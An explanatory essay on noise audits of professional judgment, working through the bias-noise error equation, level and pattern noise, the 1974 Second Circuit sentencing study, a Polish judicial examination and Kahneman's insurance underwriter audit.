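# Noise audits of professional judgment in underwriting, sentencing and medicine, and what they imply for expert grading of AI work

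## What a noise audit measures

A noise audit is a study in which many professionals independently judge identical cases, so that the variation in their judgments can be measured. Most of the subject's vocabulary comes from *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Kahneman's interest began with an audit of underwriters at an insurance company. Researchers had already given invented cases to US federal judges in a similar survey in 1979. These studies tested whether another equally qualified professional would have given the same answer, and anyone who hires experts to grade AI work now faces the same question.

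### One case, several judges

Suppose a financial firm wants insurance against fraud, and four underwriters at one insurer each read the file alone. They quote annual premiums of $9,000, $11,000, $13,000 and $15,000 (invented figures). Normally only one of them would see the file. The client would get one quote, probably with sensible reasons, and nobody would learn what the other three underwriters would have quoted. Studying that quote more closely wouldn't reveal the $6,000 spread between the lowest and highest premiums.

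Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that nobody can identify noise in a particular judgment, because noise is a statistical property of many judgments of the same kind. He thought bias was easier to see. If a company turns down a woman because she is a woman, an observer can recognise the bias in that one decision and name its cause. Here he meant bias as a psychological mechanism. An audit needs the statistical sense of bias, which is how far a set of judgments errs in one direction on average, and a single decision doesn't reveal that either.

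Noise audits cover only recurring decisions, because nobody can measure the noise in a decision made once. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein argue, reasonably, that one-off decisions are noisy too. LSE's *Book review* (2022) quotes their claim that "a singular decision is a recurrent decision that happens only once". Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, recounts their example of President Obama's response to the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. They argue that advisers in another mood, or the same facts in another order, might have led him to a different decision.

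### The error equation

Noise is unwanted variation in judgments of the same case, and the usual measure of it is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of the judgments from their own average. Suppose the right premium for the fraud policy later turns out to be $10,000. In thousands of dollars, the four quotes then look like this:

| Quote | Error (quote minus 10) | Error squared | Distance from average quote (12) | Distance squared |
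|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −1 | 1 | −3 | 9 |
| 11 | +1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 13 | +3 | 9 | +1 | 1 |
| 15 | +5 | 25 | +3 | 9 |
| **Average** | **+2** | **9** | **0** | **5** |

The bias is +2, so the underwriters overprice this risk by $2,000 on average. The noise is the square root of 5, about $2,240. The mean squared error, the average of the squared errors, is 9, which equals the squared bias plus the squared noise (2² + 5).

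The sum comes out that way for any set of numbers. Write each error as e = b + d, where b is the bias and d is that judgment's distance from the average judgment. Squaring gives e² = b² + 2bd + d². Now average over all the judgments. The distances d sum to zero by construction, so the middle term vanishes, and what remains is

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Kahneman and his co-authors call this the error equation, and Kahneman described it to Nesterak as completely trivial. People have judged estimates by their squared errors for two centuries. According to Royal Holloway's *Carl Friedrich Gauss*, Adrien Legendre published the principle of least squares in 1805. Gauss claimed to have used it since 1795 and returned to it in two papers on combining observations, in 1821 and 1823.

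In the equation, equal amounts of bias and noise add equally to the overall error. Slides from the National Academies compare a set of estimates with a bias of 3.16 and no noise to one with no bias and a noise of 3.16, and the overall error is 10 in both. An organisation can therefore improve its accuracy by removing noise, even if its bias stays the same. If all four underwriters had quoted the average, $12,000, every quote would have been wrong by $2,000, but the mean squared error would have dropped from 9 to 4.

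Prospect's review *Signal failure* calls it counterintuitive that agreeing on a wrong number can be better than keeping a spread that probably includes the right one. It explains that squaring gives large errors far more weight than small ones. When the underwriters converge, two of them go from $1,000 off to $2,000 off, but the one who was $5,000 off improves by $3,000, which outweighs the other two changes once the errors are squared.

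The result in this example doesn't depend entirely on squaring the errors, since their average size also falls, from $2,500 to $2,000. But an insurer that cared only whether a quote was within $1,000 of the right premium would have two acceptable quotes before the convergence and none after it. The equation suits judgments on a numerical scale where large errors do disproportionately more harm than small ones, and is much less suited to a diagnosis that is simply right or wrong.

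### Why errors on different cases do not cancel

Errors from noise "add up; they do not cancel out", as Hai-Jew quotes the book, although managers who hear about noise often reply that high quotes balance low ones. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* reports Kahneman's answer, which uses premiums of $9,500 and $16,700 from two underwriters. If the right price is exactly halfway, at $13,100, the average error is zero and the insurer has no bias, yet each quote is wrong by $3,600. A client quoted $16,700 may go to a competitor, while a client quoted $9,500 signs and leaves the insurer with a risk that the premium doesn't cover. Losing the first client does nothing to offset the losses on the second.

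The same goes for two prisoners if one serves three years too many and the other three years too few. A report on the court's average sentence would not reveal either error.

Errors cancel at least partly when several people judge the *same* case and someone averages their answers before anyone acts. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018), Kahneman said that twelve underwriters assessing one risk would eliminate the noise and leave the bias. That slightly overstates the effect, because the noise of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent judgments, so twelve underwriters would still leave about 29% of it.

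### Level, pattern and occasion

System noise is the total variation in judgments of the same case by interchangeable professionals, measured as a standard deviation. An audit with several cases can split this variation into parts. In this example, three judges each sentence the same three offenders to years in prison (the figures are again invented). The number in brackets is the part of each prison sentence not explained by the case or the judge's general severity.

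| | Forgery | Burglary | Armed robbery | Judge's average | Compared with all judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 4 (+2) | 4 (−1) | 7 (−1) | 5 | −1 |
| Judge B | 1 (−1) | 7 (+2) | 7 (−1) | 5 | −1 |
| Judge C | 4 (−1) | 7 (−1) | 13 (+2) | 8 | +2 |
| **Case average** | **3** | **6** | **9** | **6** | |

System noise is the disagreement within each column. The differences between the case averages aren't noise, because armed robbery is worse than forgery and should get a longer sentence. The variances of the three columns are 2, 2 and 8, which average 4, so system noise is the square root of 4, or 2 years.

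Part of it is level noise, the variation between different professionals' average judgments. Judge C's average sentence is 2 years above the average for all three judges, and Judge A's and Judge B's are each 1 year below it. The squares of those differences are 4, 1 and 1, which average 2.

The rest is pattern noise, the variation in how professionals respond to particular cases once their average levels are removed. Judge A's sentence for forgery shows the calculation. The average sentence for that case is 3 years and Judge A is normally 1 year below the others, so one would expect 2 years. Judge A gave 4, and the pattern error is +2. The nine pattern errors sum to zero along every row and down every column, but their squares do not, and those squares average 2. So

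system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², or 4 = 2 + 2.

The squares of the standard deviations add, as with the sides of a right-angled triangle, so 1.41 and 1.41 combine to make 2. These figures treat the three judges as the whole bench. An analyst who had sampled them from a larger bench would correct for the small sample.

Judges A and B have the same average sentence, so a review of average severity would find no difference between them. But Judge B gives the forger a much lighter sentence than Judge A does, and the burglar a much heavier one.

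The differences among underwriters' prices for one policy contain both level noise and pattern noise, although strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* offers them as an example of pattern noise. To tell whether a high quote came from a generally expensive underwriter or from something in that file, an audit needs to see how the same underwriters price other policies.

The arithmetic of a noise audit predates the terms now used for it. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) traces it to a 1963 article by Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser and to a 1972 book. Generalizability theory divides the variance of test scores into variance components, each from one source, such as the people tested or the people scoring them. In one study that Shavelson and Webb describe, two interviewers independently questioned 20 disaster survivors, and two raters scored the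 interviews for anxiety. Real differences between survivors had a variance component of 1.84. The difference between the interviewers' average levels contributed 0.49, and differences between the interviewers that varied from survivor to survivor contributed 1.82, almost as much as the real differences between survivors. With only two interviewers, these estimates are shaky, and Shavelson and Webb call the estimation of variance components the theory's Achilles heel.

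The effect of level noise depends on how the scores are used. If one severe judge ranks all the candidates, the severity affects every score equally and does not change the ranking. Severity matters when different people judge different candidates, or when the score itself has consequences, as a prison term does.

Occasion noise is the variation between one person's judgments of the same case at different times. In the table it hides inside the pattern errors. Judge A's extra 2 years for the forger might reflect a settled dislike of forgery, or a bad morning, and with one sentence per cell no calculation can tell which. Verhelst (2004), in *Generalizability Theory*, makes the general point that with one observation per cell the interaction and the measurement error are confounded, so an analyst can estimate only their sum. (A bad mood that lasted through all three cases would go into Judge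 A's average instead, and pass for level noise.)

Verhelst's example is the reading test in the first cycle of PISA, the international assessment of school students. Four raters marked the answers of between 48 and 72 students in each country to 15 questions. In the five countries he lists, differences in the raters' average leniency explained practically none of the variance. He warns that this doesn't prove the raters agreed closely, because any unsystematic disagreement would be included in the leftover component, which was between 3% and 8%.

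An audit can test how consistent professionals are by showing them the same case twice. But those who recognise the case tend to repeat their earlier answer, partly to save effort and partly to stay consistent, which makes them look steadier than they are.

### Measuring noise without the right answer

Calculating the figures in the sentencing table didn't require knowing the correct sentence. Similarly, the noise calculation for the four insurance quotes used their average, $12,000, but not the right premium, $10,000. If the right premium had been $20,000, the noise would still have been about $2,240, but the bias would have changed from $2,000 too high to $8,000 too low.

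*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book, uses a shooting range to explain the difference between bias and noise. One team's shots cluster on the bull's-eye, another's cluster off to one side, and two other teams' shots are widely scattered. Someone who sees only the back of the targets can identify the scattered teams but can't tell which tight cluster is on the bull's-eye.

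A low noise figure does not show that judgments are accurate. Verhelst describes a music contest in which a young player performs Brahms badly in front of the whole jury. All the jurors mark the performance down, and nothing in their agreement shows that the player is usually better. A misleading case file in a noise audit would similarly bias everyone's judgments in one direction while leaving the spread small. Kahneman said in the 2018 conversation that people who share a bias become more confident in it because others agree with them.

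Some judgments may later be checked against a true value, as when an insurer learns what a policy cost in claims, but others never can be. *Noise* acknowledges that its error equation does not apply to evaluative judgments such as a prison sentence, because the equation measures error from a true value. Disagreement between judges can still be measured without one.

### Which variation is unwanted

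In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony insists on the word "unwanted" in the definition of noise. One could compute the same standard deviation for film critics' ratings, but nobody would want to reduce it. If two doctors give one patient different diagnoses, at least one is wrong, and the patient gains nothing from the variety. Kahneman limits system noise to judgments by people who should be interchangeable, in an organisation that wants to speak with one voice. He excludes creative work and teams whose members bring different expertise to different parts of a problem. He says variation is also useful where a selection process then keeps the best results, as in evolution.

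Whether the members of a group are interchangeable therefore depends on the purpose of their work, which statistics can't settle and the people under audit may dispute. Kahneman told Nesterak that judges see their own sense of justice as the proper measuring instrument and resist attempts to make them more uniform. Their objection has some merit because the law deliberately gives them discretion, but defendants don't choose their judge. In *Noise*, Kahneman and his coauthors expect some disagreement in any professional judgment and concede that the acceptable amount is itself a judgment call.

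A workable rule is to compare only the judgments of people who could have been assigned the case. If an insurer assigns a fraud policy to whichever underwriter is free, the gap between a veteran's quote and a new recruit's is noise from the client's point of view, even if the veteran's greater knowledge explains all of it. If only veterans handle such policies, the recruit's quote doesn't belong in the audit.

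## Choosing the cases, the professionals and the conditions

A longtime customer of a global financial services firm accidentally sent the same application to two of its offices. Both offices had the same guidelines, but their quotes were very different, and the customer took the business to a competitor. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues tell the story in *Noise*, a magazine article that preceded the book. A noise audit makes this comparison deliberately, with more people and usually more cases. The organisers decide what goes into each file, who reads it and under what conditions. Any of these decisions can make professionals look more or less consistent than they are at work.

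Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein give a procedure for noise audits in an appendix to their book, and The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* summarises it. The audit team needs subject experts, a project manager, the professionals whose judgments it will compare, and a senior sponsor who is responsible for the quality of those judgments.

### Real or invented cases

No two defendants in court records are identical, so a researcher who finds that one judge punishes burglars more harshly than another can't rule out that the harsher judge had more serious cases. Statistical adjustment only helps with differences that somebody recorded. An audit avoids this problem by giving everyone the same file, but the task is less realistic. *Risk assessment and decision making about in-labour transfer from rural maternity care* describes this trade-off in midwifery and obstetrics, where a hypothetical scenario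 gives every participant the same information but can't reproduce the stress of a real clinical decision.

In the book's procedure, the subject experts write the cases. This is the most important step, because nobody will trust the results if the cases don't resemble the real work. *The use of experimental vignette studies to identify drivers of variations*, a review of health-care research that uses short written cases (vignettes), recommends basing them on real-life data, clinical expertise and existing guidelines. Organisers can also take a real file and change the names, places and dates. A disguised file keeps the unresolved points and irrelevant detail that someone inventing a case would probably leave out, although a participant may recognise it.

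The number of cases depends on what the organisers want to learn. A single case shows how much people disagree about that case. Several cases per person also show whether the same people always judge high or low, and how each person responds to different facts. For studies that test the influence of particular facts, the vignette review reports a usual minimum of five different representations of each fact. It also advises researchers to control the order of the cases.

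More cases take more of everyone's time, so organisations tend to use few. Commoncog's *How To Reduce Decision Noise* describes audits in financial firms where managers wrote several realistic case files and employees spent about half a day on two to four of them, putting a dollar amount on each. Two to four files can reveal a large disagreement, but each employee's average is then based on very few judgments.

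### Who takes part, and what they know

It helps to include everyone who could have been assigned the cases. Volunteers may be those who already care most about consistency, and an audit limited to them would probably make the organisation look more consistent than it is.

They also have to work separately, because colleagues who discuss a case tend to move towards each other's answers. The financial firms ran the whole exercise on one day to stop information leaking. Organisers there didn't mention reliability, and told employees at one firm that they wanted "to understand your professional thinking". The book also recommends calling the exercise a decision-making study. Someone who knows that the subject is disagreement may try to guess what colleagues will say. People therefore learn the real purpose only afterwards, which is one reason to promise beforehand, as the book also recommends,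 that nobody will see individual answers.

After the last case, participants fill in a questionnaire about the factors behind their judgments, the facts they thought most important and how they think their answers compare with the overall average. Asking these questions between cases could change how people read the next case.

An audit should allow about as much time as the job does. If an underwriter normally spends twenty minutes on a file, an audit that gives her two hours measures a kind of work she doesn't do. Stakes are harder to copy, because a careless answer in an audit has no consequences for anyone. Careless answers would add variation that looks just like noise. But some people take extra care when they know somebody is studying them, so an audit could overstate or understate the noise in their normal work.

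### Asking managers for a number first

Before the audit starts, the project team shows its sponsors the cases and the possible outcomes, invites objections and asks them to commit to accepting the results. The Uncertainty Project suggests also asking the sponsors how much disagreement they expect between two professionals and how much would be acceptable.

Without those answers on record, a manager who dislikes the result can say that the cases were unrealistic, or that everybody already knew about the disagreement. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected, and the median answer was 10 percent. The real figure can be four or five times that, according to strategy+business. The acceptable level is arguably more useful than the expected one, because it's much harder to choose a fair standard once everyone knows whether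 the organisation has met it.

### Fifty judges and thirty reports

The judges of the Second Circuit, the federal court region covering New York, Connecticut and Vermont, audited themselves in 1974. A committee of judges, lawyers and probation officers set up the experiment with Partridge and Eldridge, two researchers at the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research body. Partridge and Eldridge reported the results in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), where they point out that earlier researchers had only been able to compare different judges' sentences in different cases.

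All 43 active district judges took part, along with seven senior judges. From 16 March they received five presentence reports a week for six weeks. A presentence report is a probation officer's account of the offence and the offender, written for the judge who will pass sentence. The organisers mailed 1,465 reports instead of 1,500 because they didn't send any judge a report on a defendant whom that judge had already sentenced or discussed with colleagues. The judges returned 1,442. In those six weeks they passed about as many sentences as they normally would in half a year, on top of their ordinary work.

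The first twenty reports came from real cases, with the identifying facts changed. Partridge and Eldridge chose twenty categories of crime, mostly common ones, which together covered 73% of the defendants sentenced in the circuit in fiscal year 1973. The committee wanted more white-collar crime, so they included bribery, securities fraud and perjury. Chief probation officers then looked for cases that wouldn't strike a judge as unusual. Staff at the Center screened them, and the non-judicial members of the organising subcommittee gave final approval. The judges on the subcommittee took no part in this step because they would be sentencing the same defendants.

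This selection was sensible but not random, so Partridge and Eldridge claim only that serious disagreement across twenty ordinary cases means serious disagreement in a substantial proportion of the circuit's work. They do not estimate what share of all the circuit's cases judges would disagree on, and they warn against drawing conclusions about bank robberies in general from a single bank robbery.

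Five of the cases give an idea of the range:

| Offence | Most severe sentence | Median sentence | Least severe sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate lending and tax offences (Case 1) | 20 years' prison, $65,000 fine | 10 years' prison, $50,000 fine | 3 years' prison |
| Bank robbery (Case 2) | 18 years' prison, $5,000 fine | 10 years' prison | 5 years' prison |
| Possession of heroin (Case 7) | 2 years' prison | 1 year's prison | 1 year's probation |
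| Transporting stolen securities (Case 17) | 3 years' prison | 3 years' probation | 1 year's probation |
| Securities fraud (Case 19) | 2 years' prison, $2,500 fine | 2 years' probation, $15,000 fine | $2,500 fine |

These ranges reflect disagreement among many judges, not just a few eccentric ones. In Case 1, where the defendant was a union official with three earlier convictions, twelve judges gave 15 years or more and another twelve gave 8 years and a $20,000 fine or less. In Case 7, ten judges sent a woman with more than twenty convictions to prison for two years, the longest term anyone gave her, and five didn't send her to prison.

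The judges disagreed about whether to imprison the defendant in 16 of the 20 cases, and all chose prison in the other four. Excluding the five harshest and five mildest sentences in each case still leaves 12 cases with disagreement.

Parole would have reduced some of the differences in sentence length. The defendant in Case 1 would have become eligible for parole after 1 year to 6 years and 8 months, depending on the sentence, a narrower range than the sentences of 3 to 20 years. But parole would not have removed the difference between prison and probation.

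### Few judges were always severe

Partridge and Eldridge tested whether the disagreement came from a few "hanging judges" and a few soft ones, a problem the circuit could have dealt with by talking to those judges. They took the 13 cases with the most usable sentences, ranked the judges in each case from 1 (most severe) to 50 (least severe), and compared each judge's ranks across the cases.

One judge was severe throughout, with an average rank of 5.4 and no rank below 11th. Partridge and Eldridge found only one other consistently severe judge and one consistently lenient one. Twenty-nine judges had average ranks within three places of the middle, but 26 of them were among the ten most severe in at least one case and among the ten least severe in another. Judge 44 gave the union official 20 years and a $65,000 fine, the harshest sentence in that case, but gave four years' probation in Case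 4, a theft from an interstate shipment, where all 44 other judges whose sentences counted chose prison.

Ranks can exaggerate this kind of movement. In Case 18, a theft from the mail, so many judges gave two or three years' probation that choosing two years instead of three moved a judge from about 20th place to 41st. Some of the apparent inconsistency must come from small differences in cases where most judges nearly agreed. But this can't explain Judge 44's sentences or the wide range of prison terms in Cases 1 and 2.

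Partridge and Eldridge write that each judge might have been able to explain all 13 sentences by a rational and consistent approach, although there would have to be several such approaches among the fifty judges. They don't conclude that the judges were erratic. They define disparity as different treatment by different judges, which excludes the effects of one judge's changing mood. But each judge sentenced each defendant only once, so their data can't separate those effects from differences between judges.

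The 32 more experienced judges, who had joined the bench by August 1968, disagreed with one another about as widely as the 18 who had joined since July 1971. Judges in the Eastern District of New York were probably a little more severe than the rest, and those in the smaller districts a little less severe, but judges within a district differed from one another by much more.

The researchers used the last ten reports to test whether particular facts caused the disagreement. They divided the judges at random into two groups and gave each group a slightly different version of the same report. In one report, for example, the defendant had pleaded guilty in one version and gone to trial in the other. Only one of the ten changes made a statistically significant difference. A gambling defendant got heavier sentences when most of the earlier arrests had led to convictions than when most had led to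 dismissals. Even in that case, judges disagreed about as much within one version as within the other.

The judges also answered direct questions about changed facts. When asked about a doctor whom a jury had convicted, 19 of 47 said they would have given a lighter sentence if the doctor had pleaded guilty, and 24 said they wouldn't. The judges clearly disagreed on principle, but Partridge and Eldridge found no sign that settling the disagreement would have narrowed the range of sentences much.

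### The "paper defendant"

The experiment was done entirely on paper, so the judges never met the defendants and nobody went to prison as a result of their decisions. Partridge and Eldridge call this probably the most serious problem with their method, and they discuss its two parts separately.

They worried less that the judges had not met the defendants. Depending on the impression a defendant made, a meeting might have led all the judges to give lower sentences or all of them to give higher ones, but the differences between the judges' sentences would have stayed much the same. A meeting would narrow the range only if it made the severe judges more lenient and the lenient ones more severe, which they thought unusual.

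It may be less unusual than they supposed. A judge who doesn't know something about a defendant has to assume something, and a severe judge may assume the worst where a lenient one assumes the best. Meeting the defendant could then correct both judges in opposite directions. The experiment didn't test this, since all the judges worked from written materials.

The judges sometimes found the information too thin. In the first twenty cases, 34 of the 972 responses were requests for more information, or orders to send the defendant for observation first. The problem was worst in Case 28, where the defendant was addicted to heroin. Twenty judges declined to sentence him, and only 22 gave sentences that the researchers could rank. Forcing the 20 to answer would have produced some guesses, but leaving them out loses the judges who were most cautious about that case. Organisers can avoid some of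 this by trying out a file on a few professionals beforehand and asking what's missing.

Partridge and Eldridge took the lack of real consequences more seriously. They accept that the judges must have weighed these sentences less carefully than real ones, and cite the unlawful sentences in the returns as a sign of this. Ambiguous and unlawful sentences together made up 37 of the 972. Judges who are already inclined to be tough or to risk probation may also find it easier to do so when there is no family to hurt and there are no future victims.

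They tested this worry indirectly. They reasoned that a judge who had sentenced many similar defendants would rely on that experience, even in an exercise. So they picked eight cases with familiar offences and looked only at the 32 longer-serving judges. The sentences varied almost as much as before, and the ranges in Cases 1 and 2 were still 3 to 20 years and 5 to 18 years. They conclude that the exercise overstated the real disagreement only slightly, if at all.

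This is good evidence that unfamiliar cases and new judges didn't cause the spread. It is weaker evidence against carelessness, because an experienced judge can be careless with a familiar case too.

The experiment also left out a source of disagreement found in real courts. Every judge read the same report by the same fictitious probation officer, whereas real officers would describe similar defendants differently. Real officers' recommendations might bring sentences within a district closer together, but the fictitious officer's recommendations had no significant effect in the two cases that tested them. Partridge and Eldridge think that using identical reports probably understated the disagreement overall. But they accept that in the Eastern District, where judges normally consulted two colleagues before sentencing, the real sentences were presumably closer together than the experimental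 ones.

In Case 8, a mail fraud, a clerical error left some judges' copies of the report without the last page, which contained a recommended sentence. The missing page may explain some of the variation in that case.

Discussion among the judges is a less worrying flaw here than in most audits. The judges had six weeks to compare notes, and they almost certainly knew the purpose of a study that their own circuit had set up. But discussing the cases and knowing the study's purpose would both tend to bring their sentences closer together, so neither can explain why the sentences were so far apart.

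### A Polish examination

Half a century later, Uhl and Pickett (2025), in *Noise in judicial decision‐making*, used an early-career judicial examination in Poland as a ready-made noise audit. Each examinee received the same court file of more than 100 pages and had six and a half hours to write a sentencing judgment and justify it at length. Examinees had something at stake because the result affected their career prospects.

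The 232 participants were judicial candidates, not sitting judges, although the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a doctoral student, uses both terms in its account of the research. The institute reports that 54% of the candidates gave the same offender a suspended prison sentence, 30% chose community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Two of these candidates picked at random would disagree about the type of punishment roughly six times in ten.

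Candidates who chose the same type of punishment often disagreed about the amount. Fines differed by orders of magnitude, and prison terms ran from a few months to several years. For the same theft, some candidates would have discontinued the case or imposed a fine worth about six Big Macs, while others would have given four months in prison or 300 hours of community service. The same burglary could lead to probation or a year in prison. Uhl and Pickett call sentencing "closer to roulette than to justice". That is a bit strong, since more than half of the candidates chose the same type of sentence, but the variation is very large.

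Uhl and Pickett designed the study to address what they saw as weaknesses in earlier work, in which researchers gave short, invented cases to small, mixed groups of judges who had no reason to take them seriously. Uhl calls the judges' answers "cheap talk" and worries that researchers may have mistaken inattention for inconsistency. The criticism about length applies more to the 1979 survey of federal judges, which used short case cards, than to the Second Circuit study, which used full presentence reports. In both studies, though, the judges had no reason to take the cases seriously.

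The examination mostly rules out inattention as the cause of the variation, since the candidates' careers depended on the result and they had most of a working day to produce it. A lack of information is also an unlikely explanation, because they had a full court file and still reached very different sentences. All of them were early in their careers, so large differences in seniority can't have caused the variation.

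The exam mattered to the candidates, but no defendant would serve the sentence they chose. If the examiners mainly rewarded good reasoning, a candidate could choose an unusual sentence without losing marks, as long as the argument was sound. Sitting judges have more experience than candidates, and perhaps a better idea of what their colleagues usually do. The Second Circuit results give some reason to doubt that experience would help much, but they come from judges in another country and compare those with longer and shorter service, not judges with candidates.

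Uhl and Pickett also did not have a second group read the same file with nothing at stake. Their results show that large disagreements persist when the stakes are high, but not how much larger the disagreements would have been with nothing at stake. Auditors could measure this difference by randomly assigning people to a marked or an unmarked version of the same task.

### The cost of using one long case

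The three designs make different use of people's time:

| | Second Circuit | Financial firms | Polish examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 federal judges | Employees doing the same job | 232 judicial candidates |
| Cases per person | About 30 | 2 to 4 | 1 |
| Material | Presentence reports, nearly all real and disguised | Realistic files written by managers | Court file of over 100 pages |
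| Time | Six weeks, five reports a week | About half a day | 390 minutes |
| Who bears the consequences | Nobody | Nobody | The candidate |

The Polish candidates spent a total of about 1,500 hours on 232 judgments. Few organisations would pay for that much time, and Uhl and Pickett didn't have to, because the examination was taking place anyway. Organisations that already set a common test for new staff may have similar material in their files.

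But if each person judges only one case, nobody can separate level noise from pattern noise. In the previous section's invented sentencing table, Judge C's sentence for armed robbery was 4 years above the average, and only the other two columns showed that half of that difference came from the judge's general severity.

The Polish examination used only one case file. A candidate who chose immediate prison when most of the others suspended the sentence may be severe in general, or may have reacted to something in the file's hundred pages. Adding another thousand candidates would measure the spread of sentences for this file more precisely, but it would not show which explanation is right. Giving the same 232 people a second file would begin to distinguish the two.

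A single case can also misrepresent how much professionals disagree. In the Second Circuit's bank robbery case, the sixth most severe sentence was 15 years in prison and the sixth least severe was 5 years. In the postal theft case, the corresponding sentences were five and two years' probation. An audit that used only the postal theft would have made the same judges look far more consistent. If an organisation can get only a few hours from each person, it will usually learn more from several files of normal length than from one very long one. It can then use a separate long file, with something at stake, to test whether people still disagree when they have good reason to be careful.

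## Turning disagreement into a number

The best-known result comes from Kahneman's audit of insurance underwriters, in which two premiums for the same policy typically differed by 55%. People often misread that figure, partly because it is a percentage of the average of the two premiums, not of either one. It is also hard to compare with results from medicine or law, where researchers measure disagreement in other ways.

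### The insurance audit

The company was a large insurer, and its own staff wrote the cases, which described financial firms seeking cover against fraud. Kahneman told Conversations with Tyler that the underwriters handled this kind of routine but expensive business every day. Each underwriter read the cases and put a dollar value on each risk. The premiums in the book's account were for five invented customers. Insurance Thought Leadership dates the study to 2015 and counts 48 underwriters, which Kahneman usually rounded to 50 in interviews.

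A similar exercise tested the company's claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim is likely to cost. Kahneman told the economist Steve Levitt that an adjuster who estimates too high will probably pay too much, while one who estimates too low will probably face a lawsuit.

Kahneman explained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Daniel Kahneman* that the underwriters were interchangeable, since the company assigned cases to them essentially at random.

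Kahneman also asked the company's executives to guess the gap between the premiums that two randomly chosen underwriters would set, as a percentage of the average of the two premiums. Most said about 10%. He told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that the executives expected 5% to 10%, and that a pessimist might say 15%. In the interview *Try to design an approach to making a judgment* (Frueh, 2022), he called 10% a general number that people seem to tolerate wherever work involves judgment.

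The median gap was 55% for the underwriters and 43% for the claims adjusters, according to strategy+business. Kahneman found it most striking that nobody in the company had known about the disagreement. He thought each underwriter assumed that a respected colleague would see a case the same way. Experience didn't reduce the disagreement. Kahneman suggested to Frueh that this might be because underwriters never find out whether they set the right premium, so they grow confident by agreeing with their own earlier decisions.

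### Calculating the relative difference

The audit's index is the relative difference, the gap between two judgments divided by their average:

relative difference = |a − b| ÷ ((a + b) / 2).

For premiums of $9,500 and $16,700, the gap is $7,200 and the average is $13,100, so the relative difference is 7,200 / 13,100, or 55%. The same gap is 76% of the lower premium and 43% of the higher one. Dividing by the average avoids treating either underwriter as the standard.

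With more than two people, the analyst calculates the index for every pair. The four fraud quotes in the first section ($9,000, $11,000, $13,000 and $15,000) make six pairs, with relative differences of 14%, 17%, 20%, 31%, 36% and 50%. The median is 25% and the average is 28%. If all 48 underwriters priced a policy, there would be 1,128 pairs.

Half the pairs differed by more than the median of 55%. Insurance Thought Leadership introduces the $9,500 and $16,700 premiums just after saying that many gaps were "even more extreme", but those two premiums differ by exactly the median. It also describes the executives' 10% as the expected gap between the high and low prices. The executives were asked about two underwriters picked at random, and the highest and lowest of 48 quotes would normally be much further apart than two random quotes.

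The index has a ceiling of 200%, which it reaches when one of the judgments is zero. Large disagreements therefore bunch near the top. The relative difference is 164% when one judgment is ten times the other, and only 196% when it is a hundred times the other. The fines in the Polish examination differed by orders of magnitude, so the ratio of the higher fine to the lower would be more informative.

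### From a gap to a standard deviation

The error equation in the first section uses noise expressed as a standard deviation. If judgments follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the gap between two people's judgments is simple to convert into a standard deviation.

Suppose two independent judgments come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Their variances add, so the difference between them has a variance of 2σ² and a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or 1.414σ. Half of all values in a normal distribution lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of its centre, so the median gap between the judgments is 0.6745 × 1.414σ, or about 0.954σ. Dividing the median gap of 55% by 0.954 gives a standard deviation of about 58% of the mean premium.

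The average gap is larger than the median gap because a few pairs are very far apart. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average gap is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. If the insurer's 55% were an average gap, the standard deviation would be 49% of the mean premium.

Both conversions assume that every pair of premiums has the same average as the full set. In some pairs both premiums are high, and in others both are low. Allowing for this reduces the 58% to about 56%.

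A bigger problem is that premiums this noisy can't follow a normal curve. If they did, with a standard deviation of 58% of the mean, about 4% of underwriters would quote a premium below zero. Prices can't fall below zero but have no fixed ceiling, so they usually have a long tail of high values.

Economists often describe such prices with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the prices follow a normal curve. The conversion then uses the ratio of the two premiums. A relative difference of 55% means the higher premium is 1.76 times the lower one, and the natural logarithm of 1.76 is 0.564. Dividing by 0.954, as before, gives a standard deviation of 0.592 for the logarithms. The standard deviation of the prices themselves is then √(e^(0.592²) − 1), or about 65% of the mean.

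Here are the results for both groups of staff, with the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean judgment:

| | Normal | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriters, if 55% is the median gap | 58% | 65% |
| Underwriters, if 55% is the average gap | 49% | 57% |
| Adjusters, if 43% is the median gap | 45% | 48% |
| Adjusters, if 43% is the average gap | 38% | 42% |

The book reports medians, so the first and third rows apply. The shape of the distribution matters more for the underwriters, because skew has a larger effect when the spread is wide. A few very high quotes would raise the standard deviation a lot but hardly change the median gap. Without the individual premiums, nobody can tell whether 58% or 65% is closer, but both are far above the roughly 10% that the executives' guess implies.

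Under either distribution, only about one pair of underwriters in ten would come within 10% of each other. Noise also harms accuracy more than a comparison of 55% with 10% suggests, because mean squared error includes the square of the noise. A gap 5.5 times as large as expected adds about 30 times as much to that error.

### One audit or two?

In 2016, five years before the book, Kahneman and colleagues published results from the same index in *Harvard Business Review*. They examined ten decisions at two financial services organisations, which they didn't name:

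| | Decisions | Range of the index | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation A | 6 | 34% to 62% | 48% |
| Organisation B | 4 | 46% to 70% | 60% |

For each decision, they averaged the relative differences over all pairs of employees. As in the insurance audit, more experienced staff did not appear to agree more closely.

The article's data appear to be different from the book's. The article describes two organisations, while Kahneman told Levitt about two units of one insurance company, and the article's six and four decisions don't match the book's five customers. If the audits are separate, their similar results are stronger evidence than one audit reported twice.

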